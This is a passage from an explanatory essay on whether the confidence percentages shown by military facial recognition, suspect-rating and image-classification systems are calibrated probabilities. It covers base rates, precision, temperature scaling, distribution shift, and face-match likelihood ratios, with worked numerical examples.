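# Calibration and trust in the probability estimates of military facial recognition and predictive algorithms

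## What do the percentages on a targeting screen claim?

Armed forces collect more surveillance data than their analysts can look at, and they increasingly use software to sort it. Much of that software is decision-support systems, which gather data and make recommendations while a person formally decides. Some of the recommendations concern individual people, and some come with a confidence score, a number the system attaches to its output. The score is often a percentage, which makes it look like a probability, but it may not be one. Whether an operator should trust the score depends first on what it is a percentage of.

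In a hypothetical example, an operator watches a man in a courtyard through a drone's camera. The software shows two figures beside him: 90 percent that he is the man the operator is looking for, and 87 percent that he is alone.

The two figures concern different things, although they look alike. The 90 concerns the man's identity, which will not change in the next ten minutes. The 87 concerns who else is within reach of the weapon, which changes if a child comes through a door. A strike based on a wrong identification kills the wrong man, and one based on a correct identification also kills bystanders if the judgement about who is nearby is wrong.

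A commander who means to hit this man and no one else needs the chance that both statements are true, and neither figure gives it. Suppose, generously, that both numbers are true probabilities. If the errors are unrelated, the chance is 0.90 × 0.87, or about 78 percent. It can rise to 87 percent if the errors tend to occur together, perhaps because the picture is poor, and it drops to 77 percent if they never do. At least one of the two statements is therefore false in 13 to 23 percent of such cases.

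### Faces, suspects and scenes

A percentage about identity usually begins as a similarity score. The software turns each of two face images into a list of numbers and measures how close the lists are. The score reflects how alike the images are, so a man's brother may also score high. *The hyperwar is here* (Khan and Kumar, 2026) relays a New York Times account of the killing of the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, in which Israeli agents used a remotely controlled machine gun programmed to recognise only his face. Such software has to compare a camera image with a stored one, and somebody has to decide how similar they must be to count as a match.

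Rating a person as a suspected fighter differs from matching faces and does not require a reference photograph. The software takes in calls, contacts, posts and movements and places the person on a scale. Israel's Lavender is the best-known reported case. A face match is correct if the face belongs to the man in the photograph. It is much less clear what would make a rating correct, because "fighter" might cover an armed member of a unit, its cook, or a man who once lent it a truck.

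Lie detection has the same problem. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US government, describes the Department of Energy's screening of its own employees. Among the first 2,000 people tested, 85 showed a suspicious response, and examiners cleared them after they admitted minor infractions. The same 85 charts count as false alarms if the test was meant to detect serious security breaches (barring any that nobody admitted), and as hits if it was meant to detect any infraction. The council found no stable agreement, in any organisation that used such screening, on what the test was meant to detect. People need to agree on what a rating of suspected fighters is meant to detect before they can call it 90 percent or 50 percent accurate.

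The 87 percent belongs to a third type of output, a judgement about a scene. It combines detection (does the camera show anyone else?) with a forecast (will anyone else be there when the weapon lands?). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes two similar tools from the data company Palantir. One searches user-selected data sets for schools, hospitals and housing within a chosen radius of a proposed target. The other shows AI detections of civilians, which the user confirms or rejects. The article mentions no probability that a target is alone. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* proposes an alert for additional people who appear around a target. This would be useful, but the absence of an alert is weaker evidence than an alert, because a roof may be blocking the camera's view.

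Software makers tend to use the word "confidence" for all of this. IBM's *Confidence score*, a page from the manual of a civilian inspection product, says that a score of 0.75 means the model has "a confidence of 75%" that it has identified an object correctly. This definition is circular and doesn't establish that three out of four such identifications are correct, though most readers will take it that way.

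### From the sensor to the commander

Armies publish little about what their screens show, so a fictional example is the easiest way to follow a percentage through the whole process. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story published in July 2026 by Airwars with the AI Now Institute, follows one attack through six stages, from sensor data to the assessment after the strike. Airwars monitors civilian harm in war, and AI Now is a research institute critical of the AI industry. The countries, the town and the man in the story are invented, but Airwars and AI Now say advanced militaries already use the technology in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

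Software looks for anomalies in satellite images of a town from which an enemy force has launched attacks. In a month it flags twelve sites, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The military then tracks every phone that enters the building, dozens a day. One of the phones sends a text message, and a program's translation of it contains the words "launching soon". The analyst does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. The phrase triggers an emergency protocol, and telecoms records tie the phone to a 30-year-old man named Christo.

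A scoring system has already rated the residents from 1 to 10 for their "likelihood" of belonging to the enemy army. Christo has a seven, and the system classes everyone at seven or above as a member. Because the threat counts as imminent, the analyst has three minutes to review the evidence. The software flags two Facebook posts as possible endorsements of the enemy. About 30 percent of Christo's Facebook connections are enemy personnel, he has called such people six times in two weeks, and cameras have placed him near a major enemy base three times. The analyst skips the rest of the evidence and confirms the rating. Command then signs off and sends a drone.

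A rating of seven on a scale from 1 to 10 does not necessarily mean a 70 percent chance that someone is a fighter. Seven in ten people with this rating might be fighters, or one in ten. Once the system applies its cut-off, a man who barely reaches it and a man far above it get the same classification. The evidence can also be weaker than the number of items suggests, because several items may have the same cause. A resident of a town where an army operates might have a cousin in that army, and that relationship alone could explain the resident's calls, online connections and visits near the base.

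The analyst could not check the translation of the one phrase that made Christo a suspect and also set the three-minute limit, so a single error could have both raised the suspicion and cut the time for doubting it. In *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a Democracy Now! interview about the project, Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, described different algorithms in a chain, each feeding the next. She gave a real example from an Associated Press investigation of Israeli targeting in Gaza. By her account, a language model took an Arabic word for a payment to mean a payload, and people went onto a target list as a result. Someone caught that error. If a translation, a phone registration and a rating are each right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, all three are right only 73 percent of the time, which the final rating does not show.

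The drone finds three trucks and four people loading crates. Software classes the four as military-aged males from their size and gait, and the analyst urgently recommends a strike before the convoy leaves. The written narrative has not established by this point that any of the four is Christo, and it never gives the software's confidence as a percentage. A figure like the 90 would apply to the step where the system matches a person on the screen to a name, which the story skips. A figure like the 87 would apply to the drone's picture of the scene.

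Critics of military AI wrote this story to show how things go wrong, so it isn't evidence of how often they do. Its notes state, without giving a rate, that risk-profiling models "often overclassify civilians as combatants". The general structure is realistic, though. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in March that Palantir's Maven Smart System had combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield and generated courses of action for strike units. The short review is also plausible. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, gives its commander ninety seconds.

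### Threshold, false positive rate, precision and base rate

The cut-off at seven is a threshold, the score at or above which a system reports a match or flags a person. Someone chooses it, and lowering it means the system misses fewer fighters but flags more people who are not fighters.

When a system flags residents as fighters, its false positive rate is the share of non-fighters it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged people who are fighters. The two are easy to confuse, but a commander deciding whether a flagged man is a fighter needs the precision. Calculating it from the false positive rate also requires the base rate, which is the share of fighters among everyone the system examines.

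An invented example shows how much the base rate matters. A system examines 10,000 people, correctly flags 90 percent of the fighters among them, and wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else.

| | 100 fighters in 10,000 | 3,000 fighters in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 90 | 2,700 |
| Others flagged | 990 | 700 |
| All people flagged | 1,080 | 3,400 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 79% |

With 100 fighters, eleven out of every twelve people flagged are not fighters. With 3,000, about four out of five are. The software is identical in the two columns, and in both it classifies 9,000 of the 10,000 people correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 90 percent accuracy in either place. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of fighters the system catches and *f* the false positive rate, then

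precision = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With *d* at 90 percent and *f* at 10, precision reaches 90 percent only when half of the people examined are fighters.

Military analysts look at people who have already drawn attention, such as visitors to a suspicious building, rather than rating a whole town and shooting at everyone on the list. Fighters are more common among these people, which can move a system a good way towards the right-hand column. But the filter often uses the same signs as the rating. Civilians who visit watched buildings and call suspect phone numbers also get high ratings, so the false positive rate within the filtered group probably rises above 10 percent too. Analysts can also review the system's recommendations, but at three minutes a case, one analyst would need 54 hours to get through the 1,080 people in the left-hand column, and would have to reject eleven of every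 twelve recommendations to get them right.

The National Research Council worked through a harsher case for the polygraph: 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which was better than the council thought real polygraphs could manage. With a threshold that catches 8 of the spies, 1,606 people fail the test and 1,598 of them are loyal, a precision of about half a percent. With a stricter threshold, only 41 people fail, but just 2 of them are spies, and the other 8 spies pass. The council concluded that if agencies used such screening at all, a failed test should only trigger a detailed investigation and should not be the basis for action against an employee. Spies in a laboratory are presumably much rarer than fighters in a contested town, so these figures are at the low end of the precision to expect in targeting. In *Protecting Individual Privacy in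 the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), the council also expected significant rates of false positives from data-analysis tools, especially highly automated ones, even in well-managed programmes.

### Good rankings and true numbers

Discrimination and calibration are separate measures of how well a system performs. Discrimination is how well it ranks true cases above false ones, regardless of the numbers it assigns. Calibration is how closely its stated probabilities match actual frequencies. In a perfectly calibrated system, 90 percent of the cases given a probability of 90 percent prove true.

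A model can rank cases well and still give inaccurate probabilities. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a model that estimates whether another AI system has misbehaved, using 31 sets of test cases. On the median set, a randomly chosen true case had about a 90 percent chance of scoring above a randomly chosen false one. But the model's average stated probability differed from the actual share of true cases by a median of 12.5 percentage points, which the paper attributes to base rates that varied between sets. The probabilities looked well calibrated when all the sets were pooled, so an overall test would not have revealed the problem. They were still useful for sorting decisions, since keeping only the half with probabilities furthest from 50 percent raised median accuracy from 79 to 93 percent.

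A system can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling people apart, as it would be if it gave each of the 10,000 people in the left-hand column a 1 percent chance of being a fighter. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains when calibration matters, using software that reviews computer code as an example. Good ranking is enough for triage, where the most confident outputs go through and people check the rest, but a rule that acts on a fixed percentage requires the percentages to be calibrated.

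An operator cannot tell from the number which of these he has. In the opinion piece *Military AI*, Oktenli also imagines a screen that reads 87 percent, and points out that the figure looks the same whether the case resembles those on which engineers validated the system or is entirely new to it. In the worked example, suppose engineers tune the system where 3,000 in 10,000 people are fighters, so that it correctly shows 79 percent beside each person it flags. An army then moves it to a district where only 100 in 10,000 are fighters. The system may separate fighters from others as well as before, but it still shows 79 percent. This matters little to an analyst who uses the flags to decide whose file to open first, but a commander who reads the 79 as the chance that this man is a fighter overestimates that chance by a factor of more than nine.

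## Are the confidence scores of neural networks well calibrated?

Neural networks' confidence scores are usually not well calibrated straight after training, but engineers can often correct them with one simple adjustment. The adjustment works on images similar to those used to fit it and tends to fail on images that differ from them.

Checking calibration requires a stack of past outputs for which somebody knows the right answers. A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence *c* it can state,

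P(correct | stated confidence = *c*) = *c*.

The left side is the share of correct outputs among those with a stated confidence of *c*. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives essentially this definition and notes that no real system can meet it exactly. A score can meet the definition in one district but not in another, like the 79 percent in the earlier example.

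An exact score such as 0.8931 may occur only once in a test, so testers group similar scores into bins and compare the stated confidence in each bin with the share of identifications that were correct. The example below uses an invented system with 3,000 identifications.

| Stated confidence | Identifications | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 500 | 300 | 60% | 0 points |
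| 70% | 600 | 390 | 65% | 5 points |
| 80% | 900 | 648 | 72% | 8 points |
| 90% | 1,000 | 780 | 78% | 12 points |

A reliability diagram plots the share of predictions that are correct against the system's confidence in them. A perfectly calibrated system's curve follows the diagonal. This curve starts on the diagonal and drops further below it as confidence rises, which means the system is overconfident. Points above the diagonal would mean it was underconfident.

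The expected calibration error averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases:

(500 × 0 + 600 × 5 + 900 × 8 + 1,000 × 12) / 3,000 = 7.4 percentage points.

An operator who acts only on scores of 90 percent is worse off than this average suggests. Of his 1,000 identifications, 220 are wrong, while he would expect 100 from the scores. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also give the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin. In this example it is 12 points.

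The Brier score measures the error of each output separately. It squares the difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), then averages over all cases, so lower is better. A correct identification at 90 percent scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. The system in the table scores 0.210, and relabelling each bin with its true share correct would improve this to 0.203. A system that printed 70.6 percent, the overall share correct, beside every identification would have an expected calibration error of zero. Its Brier score would be 0.208, slightly better than the original's, because the original's overconfidence raises its score by more than its weak ability to rank correct identifications above wrong ones lowers it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), a study of models for satellite and aerial images, uses both measures because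 a system can have a calibration error of zero even when its probabilities carry no information about individual cases.

Small tests are not much use for checking calibration in the highest-confidence bin. A system that reports 90 percent confidence but is right only 78 percent of the time will still get at least 18 out of 20 identifications right in about 15 percent of tests, and so appear well calibrated. With 1,000 cases, chance typically shifts the measured accuracy by only about one percentage point.

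A large test can show perfect calibration overall and still hide a serious error. Suppose a system assigns 90 percent confidence to 1,000 identifications, and 900 are correct. It was right on 760 of the 800 pictures taken in clear daylight (95 percent), but on only 140 of the 200 hazy pictures taken at dusk (70 percent). The two errors cancel, so the measured calibration error is zero, but an operator looking at a hazy picture taken at dusk sees a confidence of 90 percent when it should be 70. Testers could find this by splitting the results by lighting, if they had recorded it. The same can happen with districts, types of clothing or camera models, and testers can't split the results by everything.

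### How a network arrives at 90 percent

An image classifier takes in a picture as a long list of pixel values. Its layers multiply the values by weights, which are numbers set during training, and add up the results, until the last layer produces one number for each class the system can name. These numbers are called logits, and they can be of any size, including negative. A function called softmax turns them into percentages. If *z*ₖ is the logit for class *k*, then

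share for class *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the classes.

Suppose a classifier has three classes and produces logits of 4.0 for a pickup truck, 1.5 for an ambulance and 0.5 for a bus. The exponentials are 54.6, 4.5 and 1.6, which add up to 60.7, and dividing each by this total gives 90, 7 and 3 percent.

The percentages always add up to 100, so the software divides them among pickup trucks, ambulances and buses even if the vehicle is a water tanker. Only the differences between the logits matter, so logits of −4.0, −6.5 and −7.5 also give 90, 7 and 3 percent, even though such low values might come from a picture that doesn't look much like any of the three. The calculation doesn't ensure that answers scored at 90 percent are right 90 percent of the time, and *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* identifies this as a cause of overconfident errors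 in image classifiers.

Training should make a network's confidence match its accuracy, and partly does. An algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty on pictures with known labels, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the right label. The penalty is 0.105 when that probability is 90 percent and 0.010 when it is 99 percent. A large network can eventually classify nearly all of its training pictures correctly. Training can then still reduce the penalty by pushing the logits further apart, which raises the network's confidence. The network also becomes more confident about new pictures, but it makes more mistakes on them than on the training pictures.

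Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the network's error rate on test pictures fell from 29 to 27 percent, but its probabilities for the same pictures got worse, as measured by the logarithmic penalty. Networks that were deeper, wider, or trained with weaker limits on the size of their weights had larger calibration errors in these experiments, although Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved the cause.

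Their preferred remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by a single number, the temperature *T*, before the softmax step. With *T* at 1.5, the logits in the example become 2.67, 1.00 and 0.33, and the probability for the pickup truck falls from 90 to 78 percent. The ranking of the classes doesn't change, so the classifier's answers and accuracy stay the same. Engineers choose the *T* that gives the lowest penalty on labelled pictures kept out of training. Temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error of the 110-layer network from 12.7 to 1.0 points, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, from 5.5 to 1.9.

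A single temperature can't correct every kind of error. In the table above, a temperature that lowers scores in the 90s to 78 also lowers those in the 60s, which were already right. Guo and colleagues also assumed that the pictures used for training, adjustment and testing come from the same distribution, which an army can rarely count on.

### Newer classifiers and unfamiliar photographs

Most neural networks in 2017 were overconfident, and people still often describe neural networks that way. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three established image classifiers with three newer ones and found that the newer ones tend to be underconfident on familiar kinds of picture. The newer ConvNeXt classified 86.2 percent of ImageNet test pictures correctly and had an expected calibration error of 9.4 points. The older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8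 percent, but better calibrated, with an error of 3.8 points. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration errors to 1.6 points for ConvNeXt and 2.1 points for the Vision Transformer.

An operator who knows only that his software uses a neural network can't tell whether to adjust its scores up or down. The results on ImageNet also did not carry over to medical images. On all four medical collections in the study, convolutional networks, an older design, were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of the models' generation. Armies would have to measure calibration on the kind of images they use.

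A test can also make a system look better than it is if its pictures were already on the internet, because the system may have trained on them. In *Artificially Intelligent Vision Systems are Overconfident, Like Humans*, a blog post from Don Moore's research group at Berkeley's Haas business school, Wang, Thai and Moore describe a test that avoids this. They asked 100 online workers to take 15 pictures each of objects in and around their homes, and kept the 1,208 that followed the instructions. Microsoft Azure, Facebook's Detectron2, Amazon Rekognition and Google Vision labelled the objects and gave a confidence for each label. People did the same. A separate group of people then judged each label by estimating what percentage of other people would say the thing was in the picture.

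| | Average confidence | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Four vision systems, all labels | 46% | 44% |
| People, all labels | 75% | 66% |
| Four vision systems, labels at 80% or above | 90% | 63% |
| People, labels at 80% or above | 94% | 70% |

Among high-confidence labels, the vision systems' confidence was off by 27 points and people's by 24. Over all labels, the systems look well calibrated and people look overconfident, but the systems listed many low-confidence labels, whereas people mostly named things they were sure of. An operator whose software hides labels below a confidence threshold sees only the high scores, where these systems were least well calibrated.

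The accuracy figures depend on what the judges thought other people would say, so a correct but odd label could count as partly wrong. For example, Google Vision labelled one picture "indoor" and "font", where people put "remote" and "buttons". The post also pools the four systems, and household objects are very different from a man in a courtyard, so the 27 points are not an estimate for any military product. They show that a system can look fine on average while the scores that people would act on are much too high.

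Object detectors like Detectron2 locate and label objects in a picture and give each one a confidence score. A child the detector misses gets no score. So even if nine out of ten detections scored at 90 percent are right, that does not show how many people the detector missed.

Scores for parts of a picture don't carry over to the whole picture. In *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) give the example of an inspection system that is right on 95 percent of image patches. If an item takes up 30 patches and the errors are unrelated, the chance of at least one error is 78.5 percent. The paper adds that methods for calibrating confidence exist but are often missing from commercial and existing systems. A buyer therefore can't safely assume that the percentages on a screen have been calibrated.

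### Confidence that a language model writes

Language models are also used in targeting work, as in the Gaza case where one reportedly mistook a payment for a payload. Users can ask a language model for a confidence score, which they cannot do with an ordinary classifier. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025), a study of models that work with both images and text, prompts them to reason through a problem and end with an answer and a confidence score, which is 80 percent in the sample output.

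When a language model states its confidence as a percentage, it produces the number in the same way as the rest of its text, by generating likely continuations. The number doesn't necessarily come from a separate calculation of how often such answers are right. Testers can still compare it with results, as they would any other score, but they can't test a phrase such as "very likely" this way until someone decides what number it stands for.

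*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy at spotting AI-generated portraits. Most of the models in the June group were overconfident. Llama 4 Maverick was the most overconfident, with an average confidence of 87.5 percent and a balanced accuracy of 58.3 percent. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to real and generated portraits, so guessing scores 50 percent. GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were underconfident by between 3 and 7 points. The July group was much better calibrated. The gap for GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.1 points, and the other reported gaps ranged from 5.7 points of underconfidence to 3.3 points of overconfidence.

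The same paper looked at whether models were right more often when they stated higher confidence. In the June group, they mostly were not. The difference in accuracy ranged from −4.1 to +7.8 points and was within 2 points of zero for most models. An analyst who used those scores to choose which answers to check first would have done hardly better than choosing at random.

People seem to be better than language models at revising their confidence after they have tried a task. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 study in which researchers asked people and four language models how well they expected to do at trivia questions, predictions of football games and Academy Awards, and a drawing game similar to Pictionary. Both tended to be overconfident, but when asked afterwards how well they had done, only the people appeared able to adjust. The July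 results on portraits suggest that the best newer models state more accurate averages, at least for one task. That improvement may not extend to translating an intercepted message in a dialect.

### When the pictures change

A calibration correction stays fixed when conditions change. Suppose raw scores of 90 percent were right 78 percent of the time in testing, so the engineers set the temperature parameter to make the screen show 78 percent. If the unit then switches to a cheaper camera and outputs with the same raw score are right only half the time, the screen will still show 78 percent.

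According to Lehmann and colleagues, Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that temperature scaling often failed to correct confidence scores when the test data differed even moderately from the data used for the correction. Hekler and colleagues tested older and newer classifiers on pictures with 19 kinds of artificial damage at five levels of severity. As the damage got worse, the calibration errors of the older models grew, whereas those of the newer models shrank. The newer models' improvement was partly luck, because they had started out underconfident and damage tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, so the two errors partly cancelled.

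Temperature scaling removes this safety margin by making the scores accurate for undamaged pictures, which can make them less accurate for badly damaged ones. For EVA, one of the newer models, it increased the calibration error by 1.8 and 3.4 points at the two most severe levels of damage.

Lehmann and colleagues' results matter more for drones, because their pictures were taken from above. They took 16 image models, kept the weights fixed, trained a small classifier on top of each, and tested them on satellite and aerial pictures, both clean and with simulated disturbances such as cloud. In the two collections where every model received the same colour images, models pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures had an average calibration error of 2.3 points on clean pictures, against 2.4 for general-purpose models. Under heavy cloud, the errors rose to 44 points for the specialised models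 and 25 for the general ones, a gap that a buyer who compared them only on clean pictures would not have seen.

Neither temperature scaling nor averaging several networks made up for the damage. A third method roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean pictures. Refusing to answer when confidence was low did not help either. Under the heaviest cloud, the models were right only 15 percent of the time on average, yet nearly all of their answers had high enough confidence to pass.

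The study used simulated clouds and tasks such as classifying land cover, and retraining the whole model might give better results than training a small classifier on top. But few other studies seem to have measured calibration in models of this type. Lehmann and colleagues reviewed 152 papers that introduced such models and found no measure of calibration in any. Where the papers used the word "calibration", it referred to adjusting the sensor.

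This happens because training fits a continuous function to a finite set of examples, as Stadelmann and colleagues describe, and where examples are sparse, little constrains the function. It still returns an answer there, sometimes with high confidence. Fog, unfamiliar terrain or a new sensor can all produce pictures unlike most of the training examples. New terrain can also change the base rate, as in the earlier example of the two districts. Engineers can fit a new temperature for the new district, but only if somebody finds out what the pictures actually showed. Conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, also normally depends on test data resembling field data.

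In a 2021 radio interview, General Mike Murray, then head of the US Army's Futures Command, imagined that a gunner had to identify 90 percent of the vehicles on a set of flash cards to qualify, and said he could not see a well-trained algorithm failing to beat that. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in the US Naval Institute's magazine, answered that flash cards leave out much of the job. Rain or dirt gets on the lens, electrical noise disturbs the video, and unreliable communications drop parts of the image. They wrote that training on one kind of distortion can bring a model up to human performance on that kind, but the gain does not carry over to the others. The later 2025 study found that newer classifiers' scores held up better on damaged photographs, but the 2026 results on overhead images are still a reason for armies to be cautious.

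Deliberate deception is harder to prepare for than bad weather, because the enemy chooses what the camera sees. Suppose that in testing, the software gives 1,000 identifications a score of 90 percent, and 900 of them are right. If the enemy then adds 500 decoys in the field that also score 90 percent, only 900 of 1,500 identifications are right, or 60 percent, even though the software has not changed. A larger test would not have helped, because the correct figure depends on how many decoys the enemy builds. Combining the camera with radar or radio signals makes a convincing decoy harder to build, but Jatho and Kroll point out that every extra sensor also gives the enemy another input to manipulate. They leave open which effect is stronger.

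## What does a 90 percent facial match mean?

A 90 percent facial match usually means that two images scored highly on a scale the software maker chose, not that there is a 90 percent chance they show the same person. That chance depends on how often images of two strangers would score as highly, and on how likely it was, before the comparison, that the man on the screen was the man sought. The same score can mean a 9 percent chance in one place and a 99 percent chance in another.

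### From a face to a score

The image classifiers in the previous section choose between fixed classes such as trucks and buses. That design doesn't suit a wanted list, because engineers would have to retrain the network whenever the army added a name. Face recognition software measures how alike two faces are, so it can compare people who never appeared in its training pictures. *The use of facial recognition for targeting under international law* (Rosenzweig and Pacholska, 2025) divides the process into four steps. The software finds a face in a picture, extracts data from it, turns the data into a "faceprint", and compares the faceprint with those in a database.

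In current systems the faceprint is an embedding, the list of numbers mentioned earlier, which is usually several hundred long and which a neural network computes from the cropped face. The usual measure of likeness, cosine similarity, treats two of these lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

*s* = (*z*₁ · *z*₂) / (‖*z*₁‖ ‖*z*₂‖).

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. If each list had only two numbers, the faces (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Similarity ranges from −1 to 1.

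Training pushes pictures of the same person closer together than pictures of different people. Brown and Russell (2026) point out in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* that training makes no assumption about absolute distances. A score of 0.6 might therefore be strong evidence of a match from one network and weak evidence from another.

A vendor can turn such a score into a percentage without knowing how often matches are right. Suppose one product stretches the range from −1 to 1 over a scale from 0 to 100, so that a similarity of 0.80 appears as 90 percent. A second product sets 0 at the typical score for strangers, say 0.10, and 100 at the typical score for two pictures of the same person, say 0.70. If two pictures have a similarity of 0.64, the second product shows 90 percent and the first shows 82 percent.

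Commercial systems score faces on different scales. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (Knott, Serna and colleagues, 2025) tested five cloud services (Amazon Rekognition, Face++, Luxand, Tencent and Verigram), each of which gives a "confidence score" to a pair of faces. The typical scores for matching and non-matching pairs varied between services, so the researchers had to rescale them before combining them. A unit that changes supplier therefore can't expect a threshold of 90 to give the same error rates as before. Some systems don't use percentages at all. In an example search in slides by Grother, who works on NIST's face recognition tests, the best candidate scores 3.142 and the next 2.998. These scores serve the same purpose as a 90, but they are less likely to be mistaken for probabilities.

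Rosenzweig and Pacholska recount how the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon Rekognition to compare members of the US Congress with police photographs of arrested people. The software wrongly matched 28 of the members. Amazon replied that the group had used a confidence threshold of 80 percent instead of the 95 percent the company recommended for police work. A stricter threshold would probably have removed many of these matches. But if none of the arrested people was a member of Congress, every match was wrong regardless of its score.

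### From a score to a probability

To turn a score into a probability, an analyst needs a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the score occurs when two images show the same person than when they show different people. Suppose engineers tested the software on a million pairs of each kind, and 20,000 of the same-person pairs and 20 of the different-person pairs got scores very close to the analyst's. The likelihood ratio is then 20,000 / 20, or 1,000.

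The other ingredient is the base rate, here the chance that this was the right man before anyone looked at the score. Bayes' theorem combines the two most simply in odds:

odds after the comparison = likelihood ratio × odds before it.

If the man being sought could equally be any of 10,000 people in a town, each person's odds of being him start at 1 to 9,999. A match score with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises the matched person's odds to 1,000 to 9,999, a probability of about 9 percent. If reliable intelligence has placed the man in a compound with nine other men, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the same score raises the probability to about 99 percent.

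| Likelihood ratio | Before: 1 in 10,000 | Before: 1 in 100 | Before: 1 in 10 | Before: 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.09% | 8.3% | 50% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 91% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 90,000 | 90% | 99.9% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |

To raise the probability of a match from 1 in 10,000 to 90 percent, the evidence must be about 90,000 times more probable if this is the right man than if he is not. Good software can produce ratios of this size on good pictures, but only a very large test can show that it does. In the example above, 2 percent of same-person pairs score near the value on the screen, so a ratio of 90,000 would mean that only about one different-person pair in 4.5 million scores near it. A test with a million different-person pairs would probably contain no such score.

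An operator who sees only the word "match" has to use a cruder ratio, the share of same-person pairs that clear the threshold divided by the share of different-person pairs that do (the false match rate). If the software accepts 90 percent of same-person pairs and 1 in 10,000 different-person pairs, the ratio is 9,000. This is an average over all matches, so hiding the score discards useful evidence.

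Forensic scientists have worked with likelihood ratios for decades, and some object to building them from similarity scores. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) explains that the proper ratio weighs how similar two pieces of evidence are against how typical their features are. A score based only on the difference between them leaves out how typical the features are. If the man sought has an ordinary face for the district, many of his neighbours will resemble him, and a ratio measured on strangers from all over the world will be too high. The ratio may be too low for a man with very unusual features.

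### Searching for one face among thousands

So far the software has compared one face with one photograph, which is called verification. A phone does this when it checks that its owner is holding it. In identification, the software compares a face with every picture in a gallery to find out whose face it is. Rosenzweig and Pacholska expect verification (which they call authentication) to be more useful for killing known combatants, and identification to be more useful for attacking civilians who take part in the fighting.

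The distinction between comparing two faces and searching through many is harder to draw on a battlefield than at an airport. A traveller who hands over a passport claims to be a particular person, and an impostor must first obtain a suitable passport. The man in the courtyard has made no claim about who he is. If a drone checked every face in a market against one photograph before stopping at his, it has searched the crowd, even if the screen shows only the final comparison.

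Searches give a small error rate many chances to do harm. Take a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and a gallery of 10,000 people. For someone who isn't in the gallery, and assuming the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63 percent.

At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of a false match would be about 10 percent with 1,000 people in the gallery, and a false match would be almost certain with 100,000. The same calculation applies to a drone that compares 10,000 passers-by with a single wanted man who isn't there. Keeping the chance of any false match in those 10,000 comparisons to 1 percent would require a false match rate of about 1 in a million.

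Real comparisons are not fully independent. *On the Capacity of Distinguishable Synthetic Identity Generation under Face Verification* (2026) notes that scores between different people depend on one another when the pairs share an image. In a search, every pair shares the face being searched for. Suppose half the population has ordinary faces with a false match rate of 2 in 10,000, and the other half has distinctive faces that never match anyone else's. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of a false match in a search is 86 percent for the first half and zero for the second, or 43 percent overall. In this case, the 63 percent figure overstates the average risk but understates the risk for a man with an ordinary face.

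Some software also changes its scores according to what else is in the gallery, and the formula doesn't apply to it. *FRTE Demographics*, by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known tests of face recognition, says that such systems need separate search tests.

An operator who sees a name at the top of a list also needs to know which policy the software used to report its results. Grother's slides contrast two policies. In an investigation, the software returns a fixed number of candidates, up to eight in his example, and a person reviews them. The list always has a top candidate, even if the person being searched for isn't in the gallery. In what he calls "lights out" identification, the software returns only candidates above a threshold, so it can return nobody.

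### Attempts to calibrate face scores

Researchers have tried to adjust face scores so that they can be read as probabilities, with good results on test collections. *FairCal* (Salvador, Cairns and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that the same score can mean different things depending on whose faces are compared. Fitting a single curve from scores to probabilities doesn't fix this, because it gives every pair with the same score the same probability.

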